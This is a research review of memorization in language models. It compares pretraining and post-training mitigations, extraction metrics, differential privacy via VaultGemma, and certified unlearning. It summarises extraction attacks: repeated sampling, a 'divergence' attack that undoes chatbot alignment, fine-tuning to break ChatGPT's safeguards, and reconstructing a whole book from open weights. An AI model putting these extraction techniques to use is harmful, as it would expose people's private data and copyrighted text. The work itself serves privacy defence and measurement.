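# Mitigating memorization in language models: pretraining interventions versus post-training methods

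## What memorization is and when it can be reduced

Large language models produce text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Developers train them on very large collections of books, web pages and code, and they can sometimes reproduce passages of that material word for word. Researchers call this memorization. It matters for privacy, because the collections include people's names, addresses and phone numbers, and for copyright. The New York Times is suing OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging among other things that OpenAI's models have memorized its articles. Some courts have already relied heavily on the technical research, although it remains unclear how memorization relates to copying in the legal sense (Haviv, 2026).

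Developers can try to reduce memorization while training a model or after training is finished. Doing it afterward usually takes much less compute, but may not protect memorized text as well against determined attempts to extract it.

### How a language model is made

Software first splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple computing units joined by connections of different strengths. These strengths are numbers called weights or parameters, and a large model has billions of them. Given a sequence of tokens, the network uses its weights to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next.

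Pretraining sets the weights. They typically start as random numbers. A training algorithm then runs through the text, compares the network's predictions with the tokens that actually follow, and adjusts the weights to make the true next token more probable. For a document with tokens x₁ to xₙ, it tries to minimize a quantity called the loss:

L(θ) = −[log f(x₁) + log f(x₂ | x₁) + … + log f(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)]

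Here θ stands for the weights, and f is the probability that the network assigns to each token given the tokens before it. The loss is low when the network assigns high probability to the document's tokens.

Post-training comes after pretraining and can include fine-tuning and alignment training. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of text. Alignment training teaches the model to follow instructions and refuse some requests, which turns a program that only continues text into a chatbot.

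Decoding turns a model's probabilities into words. *The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2025) gives the example of a model trained on many fairy tales, which might assign "time" a probability of 95% after "once upon a". The other 5% goes to the rest of the vocabulary, including "midnight" if Poe's "The Raven" was in the training data. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, which here is "time". Random sampling occasionally picks "midnight", and a setting called temperature controls how often such unlikely choices occur. The program adds the chosen token to the sequence and repeats the process. In a commercial product, other software around the model may filter its inputs and outputs.

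### Memorization, extraction and regurgitation

People use these words loosely, which causes a good deal of confusion in the lawsuits. Suppose a web page in the training data contained the line "My phone number is 555-6789", an example from *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022).

A model has memorized a line containing a phone number if its weights encode the line, so that those particular digits get an unusually high probability after "My phone number is". This is true even if nobody has prompted the model. Extraction happens when a user who wants the number enters those four words (the prefix) and the model completes them with the digits (the suffix). Regurgitation is any output of the memorized line, whether or not the user wanted it. For example, a user might ask for a sample contact page and get a real person's number without seeking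 it.

Cooper and Grimmelmann argue that regurgitation implies memorization, because the digits were not in the prompt and so must have come from the weights. But a model can also memorize text without regurgitating it. They compare this to Google Books, which stores complete scans but permanently withholds one page in ten from its search previews, though they admit the analogy is imperfect. Their definition of memorization therefore covers text that someone could reconstruct from the model by any means, not just prompting. This makes a failed attempt at extraction weak evidence that the model has not memorized the text.

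The opposite error is to count a passage as memorized when the model completed it correctly only because it was predictable. Carlini and colleagues tested for this by giving the same prompts to GPT-Neo, which had trained on the dataset in question, and GPT-2, a model of similar size that had not. GPT-Neo completed about 40% of the passages exactly. GPT-2 completed about 6%, and most of these were number sequences, repeated tokens and stock phrases.

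### Why models memorize

The training objective rewards memorization. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues observed in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020) that the training loss is lowest for a model that has memorized which token follows each prefix in the training set. Many researchers still assumed that large models would not memorize significantly, because they associated memorization with overfitting, where a model does much better on its training text than on new text, and large models showed little overfitting.

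The 2020 experiment showed that assumption was wrong. The team generated many samples from GPT-2, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion weights, and picked out 1,800 that looked suspiciously probable. More than 600 were verbatim training text. One contained a person's name, address, email, phone and fax numbers, and some of the recovered text had appeared in only one training document. GPT-2's average loss was only about 10% lower on its training text than on unseen text, a gap too small to reveal that it had memorized particular passages.

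Six hundred passages is a tiny part of 40 gigabytes, but it was only a lower bound on what the model had memorized. In a 2022 study, Carlini and colleagues had access to the training data, so they could prompt models with prefixes taken from it. They estimated that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, had memorized at least 1% of its dataset.

Repetition in the training data was one of the main influences on memorization. The studied models seldom reproduced passages that occurred only a few times, whereas a 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo model reproduced 53.6% of those that occurred 100 times. Inexact copies can also have an effect. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory, describes evidence that models piece together memorized text from passages that only partly overlap, and that they memorize simpler, more regular text more easily.

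Larger models also tend to memorize more. In a sample that overrepresented repeated text, a tenfold increase in the number of weights raised the share of extractable passages by 19 percentage points. *Mitigating Memorization In Language Models* (2024) reports that, among very small models, those with more layers usually memorized more. Size also affects what models memorize. In *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024) sorted memorized passages into heavily repeated text, predictable patterns, and text that was neither. The last category made up 4.49% of what a model with 70 million weights had memorized and 11.34% for one with 12 billion, which suggests that removing repeated text may not be enough.

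Still, size alone does not determine how much a model memorizes. The 2022 study also tested OPT, a family of models trained on deduplicated data that overlapped with GPT-Neo's. An OPT model with 66 billion weights reproduced a smaller fraction of GPT-Neo's dataset than the smallest GPT-Neo model, which has 125 million weights. This may be because OPT's data was carefully prepared or because the two datasets differed, but the researchers could not tell which.

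A longer prompt can extract more memorized text from a model without changing what its weights hold. The team could extract 33% of test passages from the same 6-billion-weight model with a 50-token prefix, and 65% with a 450-token prefix.

### Four points of intervention

To reduce memorization, developers can start with the training data. Deduplication removes repeated passages, and scrubbing deletes personal details such as phone numbers. Developers can also exclude an entire source, such as one publisher's website.

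Developers can also change the training objective or the network. Differentially private training limits how far any single example can move the weights and adds random noise to the updates, which makes a mathematical privacy guarantee possible. The goldfish loss leaves some tokens of each passage out of the loss, so the model never trains on predicting the whole passage. Regularizers are penalties or constraints that discourage the model from fitting individual examples too closely. A smaller network has less capacity to store text.

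Developers can still change a model's weights after pretraining. Further fine-tuning can make the model less likely to recite memorized text. Unlearning aims to make it behave as if it had never trained on certain text, often by reversing the usual training step for that text. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reviews methods including ParaPO, which trains the model to prefer a summary of a memorized passage to the passage itself. Some researchers try to find the few units most responsible for a passage and remove them. Alignment training can teach the model to refuse requests for protected text.

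The last group of methods acts when the model is used and leaves its weights unchanged. Input filters reject suspicious prompts, and output filters block or alter text that matches protected material. MemFree decoding checks for matches during generation and blocks any token that would complete a sequence found in the training data. Activation steering changes the network's internal signals as it runs. *An Information Bottleneck for Post-hoc Memorization Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) proposes compressing and filtering the information that passes through an otherwise unchanged model.

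Pretraining interventions are changes that developers make to the data, the objective or the network during the first, long stage of training. A post-training method is anything done to the weights or the output after that stage.

### What an attacker can do

No measure is robust in general, only against someone with a given degree of access. A reasonable standard is that the attacker should get no more of the protected text from the model than from one that never trained on it. The kinds of access form a rough ladder:

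1. Ordinary use. The user is not looking for training text, but it may appear anyway. Carlini and colleagues found at least one memorized passage among 1,000 samples that OpenAI itself had published to show what GPT-3 could do.
2. Prompting with a prefix. The attacker already has part of the passage and gets the model to continue it. The New York Times did this with its own articles.
3. Repeated sampling. The attacker submits the same prompt many times and keeps whatever matches. Cooper and Grimmelmann cite a test on the Enron emails in which the share extractable from one small model rose from 1.3% under greedy decoding to as much as 9.04%.
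4. Adversarial prompting. The attacker searches for prompts that defeat a safeguard. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) introduced a "divergence" attack, which pushes a chatbot back towards its behavior before alignment training. According to Xiong and colleagues, it produced up to 150 times as much verbatim training text as typical queries.
5. Control of decoding. The attacker chooses the temperature and similar settings, or reads the token probabilities directly. In some experiments, tuning the settings doubled the amount recovered.
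6. Fine-tuning. The attacker trains the model further, through a service that the provider offers or on a copy. Researchers have used this to break ChatGPT's alignment and bring out pretraining text.
7. Access to the weights. The attacker has the whole model and can inspect it, alter it, and run it without any of the provider's filters. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model is in this position.

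The order is not strict. A company may sell fine-tuning without giving customers much control over decoding, and prompting with a prefix requires part of the text, which a more powerful attacker may lack. Still, a single test result can mislead, because a cap on prompt length might stop most people on the second rung of the ladder and do nothing on the seventh.

### The argument for acting early

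Text that never entered the weights cannot be recovered from them, however much access an attacker has. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) give the example of a website in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*: if the training data contain nothing from it, its contents cannot have affected the weights. A post-training method starts with weights that already encode the text, and may only hide it. An output filter only hides the text, and commercial systems with safeguards still leak training text, as *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) documents. Unlearning does change the weights, but no one has a clean way to find and delete a single passage in them, and the common approximate methods don't formally guarantee that the passage is gone.

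This argument applies only when every copy of a text is excluded from training. Deduplication normally keeps one copy, and the goldfish loss still trains on most of the tokens, so how much of the passage ends up in the weights has to be measured. In these cases, pretraining interventions lose their advantage in principle, though they may keep one in practice. Bogen and colleagues stress that even full exclusion does not guarantee that no output will ever resemble the removed text, because models generalize. An exact match by chance is very unlikely for a long, distinctive passage of prose, but not for a list of consecutive numbers.

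Relying on pretraining also has practical drawbacks. Differentially private training takes longer and often makes the model less accurate. The developer must decide what to protect before training begins, but a request for erasure under European privacy law may arrive years later. Retraining a large model for each request is often prohibitively expensive, while some approximate unlearning methods need less than a hundred-thousandth of the computation that retraining does. Suppressing memorization indiscriminately also removes some that users want, such as accurate quotations or the list of the fifty US states.

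Pretraining measures can also miss some of the text they target. Carlini and colleagues compared models trained with and without deduplication. Among passages with fewer than 35 copies in the original data, deduplication reduced the share memorized from 3.6% to 1.2%. It did not help with passages that had more than about 100 copies, probably because it missed copies that differed slightly.

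## How extraction is measured and what a low score shows

Percentages like these usually come from one standard test. A researcher takes a 100-token passage from the training data, gives the model the first 50 tokens, and lets it continue by greedy decoding. The passage counts as extracted if the model's next 50 tokens exactly match the rest of the passage, and the extraction rate is the share of passages extracted. In *How much more extraction risk do we find when we count near-verbatim*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues describe 50 tokens, or about 37 words, as the shortest output that researchers tend to accept as evidence.

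The test is easy to run and repeat. It gives a single yes or no for each passage, and that answer can be a false positive or a false negative. Much of the recent work on these errors comes from overlapping teams that include A. Feder Cooper, so several of the studies below share authors.

### Passages that greedy decoding misses

Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024) give an example from the open model Pythia 12B in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*. The model ranked the correct token as most likely for each of the first 36 tokens of a suffix, but as second most likely for the 37th. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token, so the output diverged from the original there and the passage scored zero. Yet under ordinary random sampling, the model had a 16.2% chance of producing the whole suffix.

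Probabilistic extraction measures that chance directly. For a suffix with tokens s₁ to s₅₀, it is the product of the probabilities of the individual tokens:

p = f(s₁ | prefix) × f(s₂ | prefix, s₁) × … × f(s₅₀ | prefix, s₁, …, s₄₉)

Here f is the model's probability for each token after the decoding rule has adjusted it. Hayes and colleagues used top-k sampling, which draws only from the k most probable tokens at each step (40 in their tests). Nobody has to generate any text. One pass of the full passage through the network gives all fifty probabilities, so the measurement costs no more than the greedy test. The chance that the suffix appears at least once in n independent attempts is then

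1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a passage has p = 1% and even one of its tokens is not the model's first choice, greedy decoding will never produce it, so the passage scores zero on the standard test. But an attacker who samples 100 times will see the passage at least once with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. With 500 samples, the probability is about 99%. The attacker may also be able to tell which output is right, since a phone number or credit card number can be checked independently.

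A 1% probability of generating a specific 50-token passage is high, because the model has to give the correct tokens a geometric average probability of about 91%, which is rare for prose it has not memorized.

The rise from 1.3% to 9.04% on the Enron emails, mentioned earlier, comes from this study. For Pythia 12B, the greedy rate was 3.07% and the maximum under sampling was 16.07%. The greedy test undercounts by different amounts for different models, so it can rank them wrongly. Pythia 1B leaked more than GPT-Neo 1.3B, a model of similar size trained on the same data, by the greedy test, but less by the probabilistic measure at every number of attempts. Choosing between two mitigations by their greedy scores could therefore mean choosing the worse one.

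Greedy scores can also overstate how much memorized text ordinary users will see. Pythia 2.8B needed more than 17 samples per passage before the share of passages with at least an even chance of appearing at least once matched the greedy rate.

### Near matches

Exact matching is the other strict part of the standard test. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, prompted Meta's Llama 1 13B with a well-known sentence from *The Great Gatsby*. The greedy continuation was right except for one punctuation mark at the end, so it failed the test, although the difference would not matter to a novelist or publisher. The exact text had a probability of 14.3%, and the version with the wrong punctuation had 14.8%.

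Near-verbatim extraction counts slightly altered copies as well as exact ones. In one study, researchers set a tolerance in edit distance, the smallest number of tokens one must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. They allowed up to five edits in 50 tokens and added up the probabilities of all the versions within that limit.

There are too many versions to check one by one, since replacing just two tokens in a 50-token suffix allows more than a trillion variants. Sampling is also slow, because reliably estimating a total probability of 0.1% would take about 100,000 samples per passage. The team used a modified beam search, which extends a small set of partial continuations one token at a time and keeps only the most probable ones at each step. At the end, it adds up the probabilities of the continuations that fall within the tolerance. The sum is a lower bound, since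 the search may have dropped some valid versions, but computing it takes only about as much compute as drawing 20 samples. The method works because memorized text rarely departs from the model's most probable tokens. A continuation with an overall probability of 0.1% can do so on at most nine of its 50 tokens.

They tested OLMo 2 32B, an open model with public training data, on 10,000 Wikipedia passages that it had trained on:

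| How a passage counts as extracted | Exact match | Within five edits |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding produces it | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Its probability is at least 0.1% | 1.42% | 2.57% |

The figures in the bottom row are lower bounds. Even so, the standard test found less than a quarter of what the broadest measure did.

The difference can be much larger for a single passage. In *The Great Gatsby*, 1,606 passages fell below the 0.1% threshold for exact extraction from Llama 2 70B but passed it when near matches were counted. For 1,289 of them, the exact text had a probability of zero because at least one correct token was outside the 40 that the decoding rule allowed. One near match differed from the book only in the spacing around a dash, and the total probability of generating a near match to that passage was 78%. Llama 2 7B had only 76 such passages, so exact matching missed far more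 in the larger model.

For longer outputs, researchers often use ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of tokens that appears in the same order in the output and the original, with gaps allowed, and divides its length by the length of the original. If the original is "the cat sat on the mat" and the model writes "the cat lay on a mat", they share "the cat on mat", so the score is four words out of six, or 0.67. Unrelated texts also score above zero because they share common words in the same order. In *Positional Fragility in LLMs*, Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues (2025) report a score of about 0.18 for unrelated passages from their books, so 0.18 is effectively zero on that material.

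### What an average hides

An extraction rate is also a poor guide to how much of any particular work a model has memorized. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that Meta and others used for training. They slid a 100-token window through each book, ten characters at a time, and computed the probability that the model would generate the second half of the window (the suffix) when given the first. They calculated coverage as the share of a book's characters that fall within at least one suffix with a probability of 0.1% or more.

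For Llama 3.1 70B, only about 0.6% of randomly chosen Books3 passages passed this threshold. But coverage of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* was about 96%, and the model had also memorized essentially all of Orwell's *1984*. Coverage of *Sandman Slim*, whose author sued Meta, was below 0.4% on every model. Both sides in a lawsuit could therefore cite accurate figures, with the defendant using the average and the plaintiff using *Harry Potter*.

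Most of the 200 books showed little or no memorization. The team picked half of them at random and chose the others to include popular titles and plaintiffs' works, so the full sample can't be used to estimate the memorization rate across Books3.

Results for the same book also depended heavily on prompt length. Coverage of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* was about 12.5% with 50-token prefixes and nearly 80% with 800-token prefixes. Anyone who ran only the standard test would have concluded that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized little of the novel.

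The tester supplies real text for every prefix when measuring coverage, so a high score does not mean that someone can extract a whole book in one go. Cooper and colleagues tested that separately with *Harry Potter* and Llama 3.1 70B, using the model's weights and full control of decoding. They gave the model only the first few words of the first chapter, and it continued from its own output, apart from chapter headings that they inserted. It produced a nearly complete copy of the 304-page book. The copy scored 0.992 on a similarity scale where 1 means identical, and most of the differences were in formatting. The researchers call this an extreme case that does not represent most of the books they tested, but it shows that memorization in an open-weight model can extend well beyond scattered snippets.

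### Comparing with text the model never saw

Short suffixes cause the opposite error, since the model may complete them just because they are predictable. Carlini and colleagues controlled for this by testing a second model. *Extractable Memorization from First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, July 2026) instead uses the same model to compare scores for training passages with scores for similar passages that the model cannot have seen.

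Researchers tested OLMo 2 32B on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 from entries dated 2024, after its training data ended. With 10-token suffixes, greedy decoding reproduced 7.54% of the training passages. The false-positive floor, calculated from the unseen passages, was 1.84%, so the model could have achieved about a quarter of the apparent extraction on new text. The conventional 50-token suffixes largely avoided this problem, with rates of 0.74% and 0.04%. The single unseen passage behind the lower figure turned out to contain older text.

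When the score is a probability, the unseen passages can also set the threshold. The tester picks an acceptable false-positive rate, then computes for each candidate passage

(1 + number of unseen passages that score at least as high) ÷ (N + 1)

where N is the number of unseen passages. If the result is no higher than the chosen rate, the tester can claim memorization. With 5,000 unseen passages and a rate of 0.1%, a candidate has to beat the fifth-highest unseen score. For 10-token suffixes this meant a probability above 95%. For 50-token suffixes it meant anything above roughly 1 in 110,000, which makes the 0.1% threshold in the books study look cautious.

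The test's accuracy depends on how similar the two sets of passages are. If the unseen text is harder to predict for some reason other than being unseen, the threshold will be too low and the test will find memorization where there is none. If the unseen set contains old text, the threshold will be too high. Cooper and colleagues found 12 such passages among their 5,000, and removing them raised the estimated memorization rate from 0.44% to 3.06% at the strictest setting. The earlier sampling study by Hayes and colleagues had a looser control because it compared Enron's business email with spam.

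Comparing training passages with unseen ones matters most when the prompt itself helps the model produce the text. In a deliberately absurd test, the 2026 team pasted passages into the prompt and asked a chatbot version of OLMo 2 32B to repeat them. It repeated 70.1% of the training passages exactly, and 70.6% of the unseen ones.

In 2024, Schwarzschild and colleagues proposed counting a text as memorized if a computer search can find a shorter prompt that makes the model produce it. One of their examples was a line from the hockey player Wayne Gretzky: "You miss 100% of the shots you don't take." Cooper's team ran the search on Llama 2 13B and found a 14-token prompt for this 17-token sentence. They also found a 22-token prompt for a 23-token remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made during the 2026 NBA Finals, long after the model was trained.

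The counterexample is imperfect. The team had to loosen the rule for success, from exact output to a high average probability per token, because the released code often reported successes that failed when the model generated text. The prompt for Brunson's remark also contained some of his own words. Schwarzschild and colleagues had also run controls, on random strings and recent news sentences, and found no false positives, but they used different models from those behind their main results. Still, one success on a sentence from 2026 shows that a short prompt alone does not prove memorization. Llama 2 may well have memorized the Gretzky line, but this method can't establish that without a control.

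Some researchers have concluded that extraction is poor evidence of memorization because models can complete text they never trained on. Cooper and colleagues reply that the studies behind this conclusion left near-duplicates of the supposedly unseen text in the training data. Their objection seems fair.

### Memorized but out of reach

The matched comparison can also find memorized text that no one could realistically extract. For whole books, the 2026 team compared each title in the training data with a later book by the same author. They removed quotations from older works, then used the highest score in the later book as the threshold. This version has no guaranteed false-positive rate because the windows overlap and a single book is not a random sample.

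By this standard, Llama 3.1 70B had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*. But only 12.3% of the book was likely to appear word for word within 100,000 attempts per passage, or 18.7% counting near matches. The weakest evidence came from passages so improbable that generating them by sampling would take longer than the age of the universe.

Cooper and colleagues therefore call text "extractable memorization" only if it passes the comparison and someone could obtain it in a realistic number of attempts. Under this definition, a mitigation could make most of a book unextractable while leaving that text in the weights.

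### Where the prompt starts

Most tests take their prefixes from the beginning of a document. Xu and colleagues found that this choice can change the result. They trained models with 1, 3 and 8 billion weights on 83 billion tokens, mostly educational web pages. About 2% was text from Project Gutenberg, a library of public-domain books, and some of those passages appeared up to 128 times. Each training sequence was 8,192 tokens long.

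The 8-billion-parameter model was trained on 500 sequences 128 times each. Given the first 50 tokens of each sequence, it reproduced the next 8,000 tokens perfectly for 248 of them. Recall fell sharply when the prefix started even 64 or 128 tokens later, and longer prefixes helped but never restored it completely. The researchers call this the offset effect and suggest that models rely on the earliest tokens of a sequence as a cue for recalling the rest.

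Xu and colleagues then trained new models with the first 4,000 tokens of each repeated sequence replaced by unrelated text, so that the repeated part always began deep inside the sequence. For passages seen 128 times, the larger model's ROUGE-L score was 0.181, compared with 0.965 in the ordinary arrangement. The lower score was about the same as for unrelated texts. They propose this placement as a mitigation and report that it did not harm the model's general performance.

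Their measurements of perplexity, or how poorly a model predicts the true text, are a reason for some caution. Converted into probabilities, the results imply that the model gave the correct next token an average probability of about 27% in passages it had seen 128 times, against about 1% in passages it had seen once. It had learned a good deal about the repeated text, even though greedy decoding recovered almost none of it. The team varied the length and starting point of the prefixes but scored only greedy continuations, so the experiment doesn't show what repeated sampling or fine-tuning would recover.

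The offset effect is probably not universal. In the books study, Llama 3.1 70B gave high probabilities to passages throughout *1984*, wherever the window started. Popular books circulate in many editions and excerpts, which may place the same sentence at many positions in the training data. A less common document might appear at only one position, and a tester who starts the window in the wrong place could miss that the model memorized it.

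### The rule for reading results

Extracting a passage shows memorization if the same procedure does not produce comparable unseen text. A failed extraction shows only that this procedure failed, because a different prompt length, starting point, decoding rule or tolerance for small changes might have succeeded on the same weights.

A failed extraction attempt is some evidence that text can't be extracted, but the strength of that evidence depends on the test. A low score after a mitigation is weak evidence unless the same test extracted text from the model without the mitigation. The evidence is stronger if the testers measured probabilities, because a passage that has dropped from the model's most likely output to its second most likely will score zero under greedy decoding but still appear under repeated sampling. This is a particular concern with unlearned models. The most convincing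 result would be that the model gives the text no higher a probability than a model that never trained on it, even after an attacker has fine-tuned both.

This standard is hardest for post-training methods to meet. That is reasonable because the model has already memorized the text, so nearly all the evidence that the method works has to come from the test.

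## What can be proved: differential privacy and other guarantees

Unlike a test, a proof can cover attacks that nobody has tried, including ones not yet invented. Most methods of reducing memorization, including the goldfish loss, have no proven limit on what an attacker could still recover. The main exception is differential privacy, which developers can apply during pretraining. Certified unlearning and near access-freeness use similar mathematics at later stages.

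### The definition

Differential privacy compares what a training algorithm would produce from two datasets that differ in a single example. Training involves chance, so each dataset leads to a range of possible models, some more likely than others. Call the algorithm M, the two datasets D and D′, and any set of possible results S. The algorithm is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair of datasets and every S,

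Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The number ε limits the factor by which one example can change the probability of any result, and a smaller ε makes the limit stricter. The number δ is an allowance for rare failures. An algorithm that published each example with probability δ, and otherwise ignored the data, would satisfy the definition, so developers try to keep δ below one divided by the number of examples.

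*Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) gives this definition and the rule that no further computation can weaken the guarantee unless it goes back to the original data. This rule makes the definition useful against extraction. S can be the set of models from which a particular attack recovers a particular passage, and the attack may involve a million prompts, further fine-tuning or direct inspection of the weights. Its chance of success is still at most e^ε times what it would be against a model that never trained on that example, plus δ.

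### Training with noise

The usual method is differentially private stochastic gradient descent, or DP-SGD. VaultGemma, a model with 1 billion weights that Google released in 2025, is a convenient example because its technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), gives the settings. Each training step works as follows:

1. The program draws a random batch of examples, giving each one the same small chance of inclusion. VaultGemma's batches held about 518,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens.
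2. It computes a separate gradient for each example. A gradient is a list of numbers, one per weight, that indicates how to change the weights to make that example more probable. Ordinary training needs only the average over the batch.
3. It clips the gradients. If a gradient's overall length exceeds a limit C, the program scales it down to C.
4. It adds up the clipped gradients and adds random noise to every number in the total. VaultGemma's noise had a standard deviation of about 0.61 × C.
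5. It divides the result by the batch size and updates the weights.

One sequence can move the total by at most C, and the noise makes a shift of that size hard to detect. A pattern that thousands of sequences share moves the total much further, so the model can still learn it. Larger batches strengthen the shared signal while the noise stays the same. In the blog post *VaultGemma*, Sinha and McKenna (2025) therefore advise training a much smaller model than usual, with much larger batches. They base this on experiments by McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025), whose *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* maps the trade-off between computing power, privacy and quality.

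Each step leaks a little information, and an accounting program calculates the total ε and δ for the whole training run. Random batches keep the total down because any given sequence appears in very few of them. VaultGemma's dataset contained 13 trillion tokens, or roughly 12.7 billion sequences. Each sequence had about a 1 in 25,000 chance of entering a given batch and appeared in about four of the 100,000 steps.

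The proof applies only if the program draws batches the way the accounting assumes. Google's engineers started with a simpler way of loading data and had to replace it. A programming mistake in the clipping or the noise would also void the guarantee, which is one reason the toolkit described in Google Research's *Differentially private machine learning at scale with JAX-Privacy* includes auditing tools.

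### One copy or ten

With ε = 2, e^ε is about 7.4. Suppose an attack has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a passage from a model that never trained on it. If the passage was in one training example, and δ is small enough to ignore, the chance rises to at most 7.4 in a million. An attacker can improve the odds by trying more often, but the same number of attempts on a model that had never seen the passage would work nearly as well.

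The limit weakens quickly when text repeats. Removing one copy from the dataset can change the probability by a factor of up to e², so going from ten copies to none can change it by up to e²⁰, or about 5 × 10⁸. With the one-in-a-million baseline, the limit is then far above 100%, which rules nothing out. In this example, the limit already passes 100% at seven copies. The δ term also grows with the number of copies.

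The meaning of ε depends on what counts as one example. VaultGemma's guarantee covers a sequence of 1,024 tokens. Google's software packed short documents together and split long ones, so a novel would occupy a hundred sequences or more. The guarantee limits how much any one of those sequences can affect the model when the rest are in the training data, but it offers almost no protection for the novel as a whole. A guarantee for each document would cover the novel, though not other copies of it or long quotations in reviews. A guarantee for each person would cover everything that person contributed, including a phone number at the bottom of a thousand emails. Sinha and McKenna agree that protecting whole users would be better where developers can tell whose data is whose, but developers usually can't do that with text from the web.

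Repetition was also a practical issue for VaultGemma, whose training mixture could include the same document up to seven times, although most sources contributed each document fewer than three times. The guarantee treats each copy as a separate unit.

These limits are worst cases, and actual leakage can be much lower. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, inserted email addresses and phone numbers into fine-tuning data between 1 and 50 times, then prompted four small models with the text that preceded each item. After ordinary fine-tuning, they could extract at least half of the items that Llama 3.2 1B had seen ten times. With clipping but no noise, extracting that share took 50 repetitions, though on Gemma 3 1B clipping did not change the threshold. With clipping and noise at ε = 5, they extracted nothing from any model, even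 at 50 repetitions.

For 50 copies, the formal limit at ε = 5 is a factor of e²⁵⁰, which is too large to explain that result. The noise evidently protects repeated text better than the theory guarantees, at least against attackers who can only prompt and sample, as in this experiment. The noise protected only the fine-tuning data, and as the *VaultGemma* report points out, private fine-tuning doesn't remove text that a model memorized during ordinary pretraining.

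### VaultGemma in practice

Google trained VaultGemma from scratch on the same mixture of web pages, code and scientific articles as its Gemma 2 models. The model's privacy guarantee is ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence. That δ, about one in nine billion, is slightly more than one divided by the number of sequences, so the definition alone would allow one or two sequences in the whole dataset to be exposed outright. Gaussian noise does not normally fail in this all-or-nothing way, however.

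The VaultGemma team also ran the standard 50-token memorization test on about a million samples from the training data and found no exact or near matches (within an edit distance of 10%). Every ordinary Gemma model in the comparison had memorized some text. VaultGemma's low capability probably doesn't fully explain the difference, since GPT-2 did memorize text and performs about as well on several benchmarks.

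The test adds little to the proof for sequences that occurred once. It would be more informative for repeated text, where the guarantee is weak, but the report doesn't give separate results for such text.

The price was a large loss of capability. These are scores from the report, in percent:

| Benchmark | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science questions) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
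| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Google describes VaultGemma's performance as comparable to that of non-private models from about five years earlier. Gemma 3 has a newer design than VaultGemma, so privacy may not account for the whole performance gap between them.

The biggest loss in the table is in factual knowledge. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) examined this loss in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* by asking models to write Wikipedia articles from their titles, then using software to check each claim against the real article. On science topics, the real articles supported an average of 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3 1B and 50.3% for Gemma 2 2B, which is larger than VaultGemma but trained on the same data. GPT-2 scored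 39.1%, even though all these articles were newer than its training data. The checking software agreed only moderately with human judges, but the gaps between VaultGemma and the other Gemma models were statistically significant.

Some of this loss is inherent in the method, because private training suppresses whatever appears in only one document, whether it is a fact or a phone number. Ramesh and colleagues also trained GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional places. At ε of 13 or less, the model learned none of them, even when a fact appeared 60 times in each of 15 passes through the data. The exact thresholds probably don't carry over to pretraining, because the experiment was very small and VaultGemma, which used huge batches, did learn some facts at a much stricter ε.

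No one appears to have published a larger privately pretrained language model since. In the June 2026 conference talk *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, Sinha still used VaultGemma as the example of differential privacy at production scale, and Noor and colleagues chose it as their privately pretrained model that November. The best evidence for private pretraining therefore comes from one small model that performed much worse than non-private models of its time.

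### Certified unlearning

Certified unlearning applies the same kind of inequality after training. A developer trains a model on the full dataset and later runs an algorithm to remove the influence of a subset, called the forget set. For any set of possible weights, the probability that unlearning produces weights in that set must be at most e^ε times the probability that retraining without the forget set does, plus a small allowance ζ. The same bound must hold with the two probabilities swapped. If ε and ζ are both zero, the unlearning is exact.

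Because the limit applies to the weights, it also covers whatever an attacker does with them later. Someone who fine-tunes the unlearned model should recover little more than they would by fine-tuning the retrained one. A valid certificate with small ε and ζ would come close to the standard that is hard to establish by testing.

Valid certificates are hard to get for neural networks. Many proofs assume that the loss is convex, meaning it is shaped like a single bowl. The algorithm can then estimate how far the bottom of the bowl would move without the forget set, shift the weights by that amount, and add noise to hide the remaining error. This argument fails for a neural network because its loss has many separate low points.

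Newer methods fine-tune the model on the remaining data with clipping and noise, much as in private training, until the noise masks the forget set's influence. Only some of them still require the loss to be smooth. All need enough noise and enough steps, and the developer must still have the remaining data.

The review *SoK* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) sorted 132 unlearning papers by type. Ninety-eight offered approximate methods with no certificate, 14 had certificates that depended on convexity, and 11 had certificates for non-convex models. The other nine used exact retraining.

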